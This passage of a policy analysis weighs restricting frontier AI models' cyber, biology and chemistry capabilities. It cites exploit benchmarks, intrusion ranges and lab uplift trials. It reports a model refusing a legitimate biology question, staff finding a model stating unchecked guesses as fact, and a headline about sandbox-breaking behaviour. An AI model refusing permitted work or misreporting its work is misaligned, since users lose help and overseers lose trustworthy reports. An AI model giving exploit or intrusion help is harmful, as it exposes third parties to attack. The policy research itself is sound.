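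Outside Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which it considered serious. Anthropic reported in May that, after about a month, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Public records show a similar jump. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos.

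These counts show that people found many more flaws, but not how much of the increase came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations that had never searched so hard might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. Mozilla's comparison is better than most because it concerns one product, but it doesn't control for the amount of searching either.

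Finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers if someone fixes them. The maker of a program has its source code, while an outsider often has only the compiled machine instructions, which are much harder to read. A single fix also protects everyone who installs it. An attacker who finds the same flaw still has to exploit it and get through a network before benefiting from it.

Attackers may benefit more than defenders from models that find vulnerabilities, because an attacker needs only one flaw, whereas a defender has to find them all. Developers of open-source software don't have better access to the code than attackers do, since anyone can read it. Fixes also take time to write and install, and in the meantime attackers can find any flaw that is easy to find with a model. These are good reasons to give defenders a head start, but they don't show that attackers would gain more over the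 long run.

Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, security experts worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, and the researchers expect language models to follow the same course once the industry has adjusted. The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for models that also write exploits, because a fuzzer stops at the crash and leaves the hardest part of an attack to its user.

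### Confirming that a flaw is real

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By late May, six independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

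Anthropic extrapolated from these rates that the scan had already uncovered nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, which assumes that the reviewed candidates are typical of the rest. An earlier sample of 198 reports gives some reason for caution, because reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time, well above what the larger review would suggest. The accuracy figures also don't cover the other 16,817 candidates, which the model had rated medium or low, or show how many flaws the scan missed.

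How easy it is to confirm a flaw depends on its type. When a program misuses memory, an automatic tool can detect the error as it happens. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that the older Opus 4.6 had found this way, and all of them were real. No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that admits someone without a password, because the program runs normally but does the wrong thing. Mythos Preview also found many logic flaws, but a person has to judge whether each one violates what the programmer intended.

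Defenders benefit most from better confirmation because their scarcest resource is time to read reports. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down even though its reports were mostly accurate. An attacker can let a computer try every lead and look only at those that work, so a false lead wastes little of their time. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview improved on older models in this area mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

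Confirming a flaw often means producing an input that crashes the program, which is also the first step in an exploit. An AI developer would achieve little by blocking these demonstrations, because weaker models can produce them too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared models on one set of browser flaws and found that every model could trigger the flaws, but most could do nothing further with them.

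### Writing an exploit

The difference between Mythos Preview and earlier models was much larger here. Anthropic had given Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to write working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs a web page's code, and it succeeded twice. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on another 29 attempts. Mozilla had already fixed all the flaws, so the experiment didn't endanger anyone.

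This was also the main reason Anthropic restricted the model. Cheng and colleagues write that they were less concerned by the model's ability to find complex vulnerabilities than by its ability to turn them into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks. They also report three other tests, two of which universities helped develop.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
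| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Gained full control of the engine's process in 21 cases | None in the same set-up; one managed 2 with its own specialised software |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws in widely used software within two hours each | 157 successes | Opus 4.6 had 15 |
| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency | $35 million | About $20 million for the next best |

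ExploitBench is the most informative of these because it separates triggering a flaw from controlling it. It divides exploitation into 16 abilities, and a program checks each one. The checks repeat an exploit with the computer's memory arranged in different ways, so a model can't pass by memorising an address. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the benchmark's creators, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, verified the results.

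ExploitGym is broader but easier in one respect, since its standard version turns off some of the defences that real systems have. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or about 17%. The test's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way, so the model solved roughly a quarter of the possible tasks. The 157 also excludes 69 attempts in which the model got in through a different flaw from the one it had been assigned, which would be just as useful to a real attacker.

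The model found flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that an attacker could trigger over a network. But Linux has several layers of protection, and several thousand scans did not produce a working remote exploit. The model did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine, combining two to four flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, since tedium doesn't slow a model down, but they expect defences that create a hard barrier to remain useful.

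Uplift depends on who can use this ability. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, left it overnight, and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled trial, and the researchers don't report how many attempts failed. The engineers could already program and worked at the company that built the model. The result is evidence of a large uplift for competent programmers who know little about security, but the uplift for complete novices is less certain.

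Attackers can exploit flaws that software makers have already fixed, because a published fix reveals the flaw and some machines won't have installed it yet. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 flaws in Linux that its developers had already fixed. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. When defenders find and fix more flaws, attackers have more published fixes to work backwards from, so widening access to AI for finding flaws makes it more important to restrict its use for writing exploits.

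Defenders have legitimate uses for exploits. The FreeBSD flaw looked harmless because a standard protection should have blocked it, and nobody noticed that the protection didn't apply until an exploit was attempted. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview combined minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. But defenders can still fix a flaw without writing an exploit, though perhaps a little later than ideal, whereas attackers can't attack without one. Exploit writing therefore favours attackers, and the defenders who most need it are specialists whom a developer can vet.

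OpenAI's models have made similar progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two models had seemed equal in some earlier comparisons, partly because testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and both models were near the maximum score on older tests. The browser attack that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra produced while experts watched shows that it can write difficult exploits, but doesn't provide a success rate to compare with Anthropic's figures.

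According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, these September models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests. Mythos 5.1 also did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of them, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The top models' advantage in exploit writing had therefore lasted through several releases.

### Carrying out an intrusion

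An exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine. To steal data or shut down a company, the attacker has to find other machines, collect passwords and gain further access without losing track of the plan. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this using cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model receives a goal and has to carry out the whole attack.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, describes tests of the model's hacking ability. The main test range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also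 solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that test individual hacking skills. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

The model initially failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In a later test, the version that Anthropic had given its partners finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model finished it. On a separate set of end-to-end tasks from the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to Epoch AI.

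The ranges are easier to attack than most real networks in that they have no staff watching for intruders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations without help once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results therefore probably overstate the uplift against a large bank, but may be about right for a school or a small hospital with no security staff at night.

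At the prices Anthropic charged its partners, a skilled attacker would save no money by using the model for such an attack. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, per attempt. At $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so each successful intrusion would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. An expert charging $150 an hour would cost $3,000 for the same 20 hours. The model would instead help people who lack the skill, or who want to attack many networks at once and can't hire enough experts.

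Prices have since fallen, which weakens that reassurance. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the earlier model's price. If Mythos 5.2 needed no more tokens than its predecessor, an attempt would cost at most $4,000.

Defenders also carry out intrusions, called penetration tests, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its systems and describe what worked. Each test covers a single client that has given permission, and the tester can usually show a contract. An attacker can run the same model against thousands of organisations and needs only a few to be poorly defended. Of the four steps, intrusion is where attackers gain most, at least until defenders have similar models monitoring their networks. One bank in Project Glasswing has already used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

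### Whether weaker models find the same flaws

Withholding the best model prevents very little if attackers can find the same flaws with a cheaper one. Epoch AI describes a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. It also reports that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

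Anthropic found similar evidence when it reviewed a disputed case involving Fable 5 with Amazon and the US government. Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Some exploits are so easy to write that blocking a model from writing them has no benefit.

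Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious flaw, and a small model correctly flags 90% of the flawed functions but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The model looks excellent if it is tested only on the flawed functions, but over the whole program it flags about 509 functions, of which 9 are flawed. A person would have to check, on average, more than 50 flagged functions to find each flaw.

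This objection is strong but not decisive, because Mythos Preview also had help. Anthropic's researchers assigned it one file at a time, and someone with a small model could automate the same search. For memory-safety flaws, a tool could discard most false alarms by checking which reported flaws make the program fail. A patient attacker might make considerable progress this way. No such tool exists for logic flaws, so the small model's false alarms would remain a serious obstacle to finding them.

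A fair comparison has to make every model search for flaws without hints. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes one such test, built by a programmer who suspected that Anthropic was withholding Mythos mainly because it was expensive to run. The programmer collected nine flaws that Anthropic credits to Mythos and restored each program to its state before the fix. The collection included only flaws that Opus had identified when pointed directly at the code. This was a sensible way to remove broken examples, but it means that the models' success at recognising these nine flaws is not evidence that weaker models recognise Mythos's findings in general. The useful result is the number of flaws each model finds without hints.

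The newest evidence suggests that the gap in finding flaws is real but moderate. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports an Anthropic test on 1,829 already public vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, a less capable Claude model tested without its safeguards, rediscovered 81.3%. The difference is proportionally larger in the flaws they missed, about 190 against 342. As Carlini and colleagues pointed out in April, a model tested on published flaws may remember the answers from its training.

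Previously unknown flaws avoid this problem. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said the model had found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, had an experience quite unlike curl's. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer had already fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak security programme found earlier in the year. Anthropic's free scanning service then sent 372 reports. The maintainer could test every one and spotted no false positives.

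Differences between the two projects probably explain much of the difference in results. Many people have audited curl for years, while radare2 has more than a million lines of code and a single maintainer who works on it as a hobby. Anthropic's service also uses custom software to build programs, run them and check findings, and pancake credits that software with much of the service's success. So part of the advantage comes from the tools around the model, which other people can build. Weaker models can find many of the same flaws, but the best model still finds a worthwhile number that they miss, especially in software that few people have examined.

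### The attack on HAWK

A flaw can also lie in the mathematics a program relies on, which makes even perfectly written code insecure. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

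Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Mythos Preview had also found ordinary programming errors in cryptographic software. One was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers could fix the code without changing the underlying mathematics. When a cryptographic design is itself broken, users have to replace it, which can take years if it is built into phones, cars and payment cards.

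Nobody had deployed HAWK, so defenders got nearly all the benefit of the discovery. The same attack on a widely used signature scheme would have helped attackers until the scheme was replaced. It would also have been harder to block, because a request to analyse a signature scheme looks like the questions many honest mathematicians ask. However, the cost and the researcher's involvement limit the immediate danger. A novice with a stolen payment card is unlikely to spend $100,000 on a mathematical problem whose solution still has to be turned into an attack.

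### From withholding the model to blocking exploits

Anthropic's restrictions now distinguish between finding flaws and exploiting them, but they didn't at first. In April, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including abilities unrelated to security. The company's researchers were most worried about exploits, but it did not yet trust any safeguard to block exploit writing while leaving the rest of the model available.

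In June, it released Fable 5 to everyone and instead blocked cyber requests, including requests to search for flaws. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* explained to the cloud storage company's customers that Opus 4.8, which answered the blocked requests, could still find real bugs, but fewer. Fable 5 could probably still mention a flaw it found during an ordinary code review.

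Anthropic then let more defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without letting them prompt it. The changes, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, give customers only specific outputs, such as a security alert or a proposed fix. Claude Security, a product for business customers that scans code and suggests fixes, works this way and now uses Mythos 5.2. An attacker could still use Claude Security to find flaws in someone else's open-source code, but would have to write the exploit without its help.

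The security company MindFort noted that Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 extended this to Anthropic's most capable public model on 1 September. Anthropic continued to restrict exploit writing, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs.

The distinction between source code and compiled programs is a rough guide to who is asking, although a flaw is equally dangerous in either. A company checking its own product has the source code and rarely needs to scan the compiled version, so those who do are more often outsiders. Some are attackers. Others are independent researchers, or customers who want to check a supplier's product without relying on the supplier, and the rule sends them to the verification programme. The rule restricts a substantial ability. Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source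 code from compiled programs, and Anthropic's researchers used this to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. The rule is less useful for open-source software, where attackers and maintainers have the same source code.

Fable 5.2, released in November, does not seem to have changed which cyber requests are permitted again. It still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and passes blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. In early testing, it blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. The drop therefore appears to come mostly from blocking fewer permitted requests rather than from permitting new ones, although the number of blocks alone isn't enough to confirm this.

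### Does finding flaws justify restriction?

The test produces different results for finding flaws and exploiting them, even with fairly cautious assumptions. In the last section's invented example, 500 malicious users would gain access, an average incident costs $20 million, and the restriction keeps out 60% of them. Each percentage point of uplift then adds $60 million a year to the harm averted. With the uplifts from the start of this section, blocking the search for flaws averts $24 million of harm a year, and blocking exploit writing averts $570 million.

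Restricting the search for flaws averts less harm than restricting exploit writing but costs legitimate users more, because almost every programmer has a use for a tool that finds flaws and relatively few need working exploits. Suppose that 500,000 programmers each value the search at $1,000 a year and the restriction wrongly excludes a quarter of them. The cost is $125 million, about five times the harm averted. If 20,000 specialists each value exploit writing at $10,000 and the restriction again excludes a quarter, the cost is $50 million, less than a tenth of the harm averted. Better vetting can reduce that cost further, since an AI developer can check penetration testers' employers, clients and contracts.

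These figures hold only if attackers remain bad at writing exploits. If another model let them succeed 40% of the time, as in the earlier example, raising the chance of finding a flaw from 50% to 90% would add 8 percentage points instead of 0.4. Blocking the search would then avert $480 million of harm at a cost of $125 million. A developer that lets anyone use its model to search for flaws is therefore relying partly on other developers to restrict exploit writing.

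Even then, a new restriction might not be worthwhile. When exploits are easy to write, every unfixed flaw is more likely to lead to an attack, so defenders need to find flaws more urgently. If the value of the search to each programmer rose fourfold, excluding a quarter of them would cost $500 million, slightly more than the harm averted. The result would depend on how quickly defenders could install fixes. Letting everyone search would probably be better for a web browser that updates itself within days. But a public search of hospital and power station equipment that owners update once a year could give attackers a long list of targets.

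In late 2026, finding flaws in source code did not on its own meet the test for restricting access. Less capable models already found most of the same flaws, and a restriction would have excluded the maintainers of small projects such as radare2, where the best models had the most left to find. Writing difficult exploits and carrying out intrusions did meet the test, because the leading models were far ahead of the alternatives and attackers gained more from access than the defenders who were shut out. There is also a reasonable case for restricting scans of other people's compiled programs, which the programs' own makers seldom need, and searches for mathematical weaknesses in cryptography already in use, which could take years to repair. Before restricting the cryptography searches, a developer would need a way to recognise such requests without turning away mathematicians.

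## Biology, chemistry and other candidate capabilities

Anthropic was blocking some questions about biological weapons well before it withheld a model because of its hacking skills. A bad cyberattack can cost billions of dollars, but a pandemic can kill millions of people. The chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic is much harder to measure than the chance that it writes a working exploit, and most of the disagreement about restricting biology capabilities is over how large that chance is.

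### How biology differs from software

A software maker can repair a flaw by sending the same fix to every machine, but nobody can do that for the human body. The closest equivalent is a vaccine. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A two-week head start like the one Google gave cyber defenders would achieve almost nothing in biology. Defenders also gain less from studying attacks, because a programmer who finds a flaw can remove it, while a biologist who learns how a virus could become more dangerous usually can't remove that danger.

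Fewer people need advanced help with biology than with code, but there are still too many to vet one at a time. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) cites an estimate that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most professional biologists work for a university, hospital or company that can vouch for them, so they are easier to check than the hobbyists who maintain open-source software.

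The physical obstacles to making a biological weapon favour defenders. A software exploit is finished once the code works, and the attacker can copy it for free. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to get materials and equipment and then succeed at laboratory work, all without attracting attention. A model can advise on these steps but can't carry them out for a person with no laboratory. In terms of the rule, the loss per incident (L) is far higher for biology than for software, and the added chance of an incident (q) is probably far lower.

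### Uplift on written tasks

Models are very good at answering written biology questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That result measures how well the model performs alone, not uplift, which is how much it improves a person's performance.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models helped 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, and the others had only the internet. Average accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them, a rise by a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests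 that experts had also taken. This doesn't show that the novices matched the experts' ability, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models on their own often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that people with more practice could have gained more. The models didn't help on one long virology task, for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 58%, and the group with them scored 53%. Much of the benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information, although mistakes in running the virology task make the comparison less reliable.

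Safeguards at the time did little to stop participants. About 90% of those with access to models did not indicate any trouble getting past the safeguards.

### Uplift in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use both the internet and leading models with their safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

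Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without (6.6%), a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a small decrease in the chance of success to a large increase.

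So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they saw, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of producing a significant result if a model had doubled the odds of success. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one process.

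Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift and one with ten that suggested uplift but was too small to be conclusive.

Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the models of late 2026. The newest controlled evidence is a written exercise in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known dangerous virus. Some used an unreleased version of the Beam model and others used Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and affected by one outlier, and that the results weren't statistically significant. Comparing a new model with one that anybody can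 download is a good way to measure marginal risk, but it doesn't show how well the novices would have done without either model.

### Do skill and materials still protect us?

People who doubt that models have lowered the barrier much can point to the laboratory trial. Even with a free laboratory, free materials and eight weeks to practise, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what a technique looks like.

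Jia and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think this explanation lumps together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years, but they argue that the simplest routes to causing harm don't require that skill. The trial gives them some support, because more than half the people without models learned to keep cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for this reason.

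A reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), also suggests that poor advice was part of the problem. It examined one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since people who spotted bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

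This matters for restriction because advice improves with each new model, but a novice's practical skill doesn't. Uplift has probably grown since 2025 if bad advice was the main obstacle then, but it may have barely changed if the obstacle was practical skill or obtaining materials. The evidence on materials favours the sceptics. When Anthropic had five teams use Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, the teams reported the least help with acquisition and production, and every plan had critical gaps.

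If beginners can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks from videos and textbooks, as Jia and colleagues argue, a model adds little at that step. Restricting it would mainly affect planning and judgement, where models still have weaknesses. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The researchers based those criteria on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

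Both sides mostly argue about novices, but people with some training may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The evidence review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes this point about users with university-level biology. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start piloting studies of uplift for experts, and warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

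### Why Anthropic widened its biology block

Until June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When the company released Fable 5, it began passing most biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. It published a test to illustrate this improvement.

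The test concerned adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, and each model had to predict which would assemble properly. Anthropic compared the predictions with those of a protein language model, a specialised system trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5 beat it by reasoning alone, with no specialised tools or training data. Scientists need to make this kind of prediction to design better gene therapies, and someone might also need it to design a more dangerous virus.

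The result is weaker support for the new block than it first appears. According to Anthropic's system card, every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward also beat the specialised system, including Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked questions. Only Mythos 5 performed as well when the researchers supplied potentially misleading training data, while the other models did worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. The test had no human participants for comparison, and shell assembly is the simplest trait of the virus to predict.

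Anthropic found stronger evidence in a planning exercise about protecting crops. It paired six biologists with experts in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant specialist outscored all three pairs that had one. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the teams with specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The results suggest that a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but they don't measure how much it helped overall, because every team in both exercises used one.

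Anthropic concluded that neither model had crossed its threshold for new biological weapons, because both were poor at producing original ideas and at strategic judgement. It said this conclusion was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Outside claims about AI-designed viruses also need care. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) disputes a well-publicised report that a model trained on genomes had designed new viruses that infect bacteria, arguing that the model was trained heavily on one known virus and then imitated it.

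A narrow block may well fail against the people Anthropic was worried about. An expert team can ask for help with ordinary research without mentioning a weapon, so a classifier that detects only questions about weapons will miss these requests. But well-resourced attackers are also the most likely to get past a wider block. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly sophisticated state would have a significant chance of reaching the unblocked model, for example by stealing its weights.

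### Does biology pass the test?

An invented example shows why a narrow block and a wide one can have different results. Suppose that 20 people or groups a year would seriously try to start an epidemic, that a model gives each of them an extra 0.01% chance of succeeding, and that an epidemic costs $1 trillion, much less than Covid-19 did. The model then adds $2 billion a year in expected harm. Suppose also that 100,000 biologists each value the model's help at $10,000 a year.

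| Block | Attackers kept out | Biologists wrongly excluded | Harm averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions only | 40% | 1% | $800 million | $10 million | $790 million |
| Most research biology | 60% | 25% | $1,200 million | $250 million | $950 million |

The wide block is better here. If the added chance of success is 0.005% instead, the narrow block is better, because the net benefit falls to $350 million for the wide block and $390 million for the narrow one. No feasible trial could tell these two chances apart. The narrow block is worthwhile even if the added chance is only about one in 800,000, so a developer can justify it without resolving the dispute about uplift.

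Experts can examine the causal path to an epidemic, unlike that of the imaginary one-in-a-billion disaster. They doubt that uplift in a laboratory would turn directly into epidemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial's estimate for a typical task almost ruled out a fivefold uplift from the models of the time.

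The wide block is much easier to defend if legitimate biologists can get an exemption. If vetting cut the share wrongly excluded from 25% to 10%, the wide block would be better even at the lower chance of success, with a net benefit of $500 million. Both leading companies now restrict biology partly by identity, Anthropic through Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose that suits their institution. Without exemptions, a block can lead to absurd refusals. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes Opus 5.5 refusing a question about a technique for analysing patient samples, though the open-weight models in the comparison answered it.

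### Chemistry

Anthropic handles chemistry together with biology, and the access programme the company planned for biologists would remove both sets of safeguards.

The evidence of uplift in chemistry is similar but more limited. Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to Mythos 5 and three others only the internet, and asked them all to plan the use of a new chemical agent. The group with the model did significantly better, and participants mostly rated its help as moderate. The model also made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. In September, two expert chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero.

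A chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person, so an attacker has to make and deliver enough of it to reach every victim. This limits the loss and makes production harder to hide. Blocking questions specific to chemical weapons still passes the test, because very few people have a legitimate reason to ask them. Blocking most chemistry probably fails it, since chemists in industry and education would lose a great deal and the worst case is much smaller than a pandemic.

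### Fraud and persuasion

OpenAI delayed GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared fake news and impersonation, but these risks have since become a lower priority. Of the twelve company policies in METR's December 2025 comparison, only those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion as a risk, and none lists fraud. The identity-based schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI cover cybersecurity and biology.

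Restricting these abilities by identity fails the test. It would burden a huge number of legitimate users, because almost everyone who writes for a living has a use for persuasive text. It would also do little to stop scammers, because weaker models already write convincing messages. Fraud may still cause very large total harm because there are so many attackers, but a provider can usually reduce it more by closing accounts that send thousands of similar messages than by deciding in advance who may use a model for persuasive writing.

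Highly personal persuasion over long conversations might warrant restriction if the best models turned out to be much better at it than free ones. A developer would need evidence of that gap first.

### Automated AI research

Six of the twelve policies cover AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates progress. The company judged in June that Mythos 5 was well short of this, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 by its staff, the company found 41 cases in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact.

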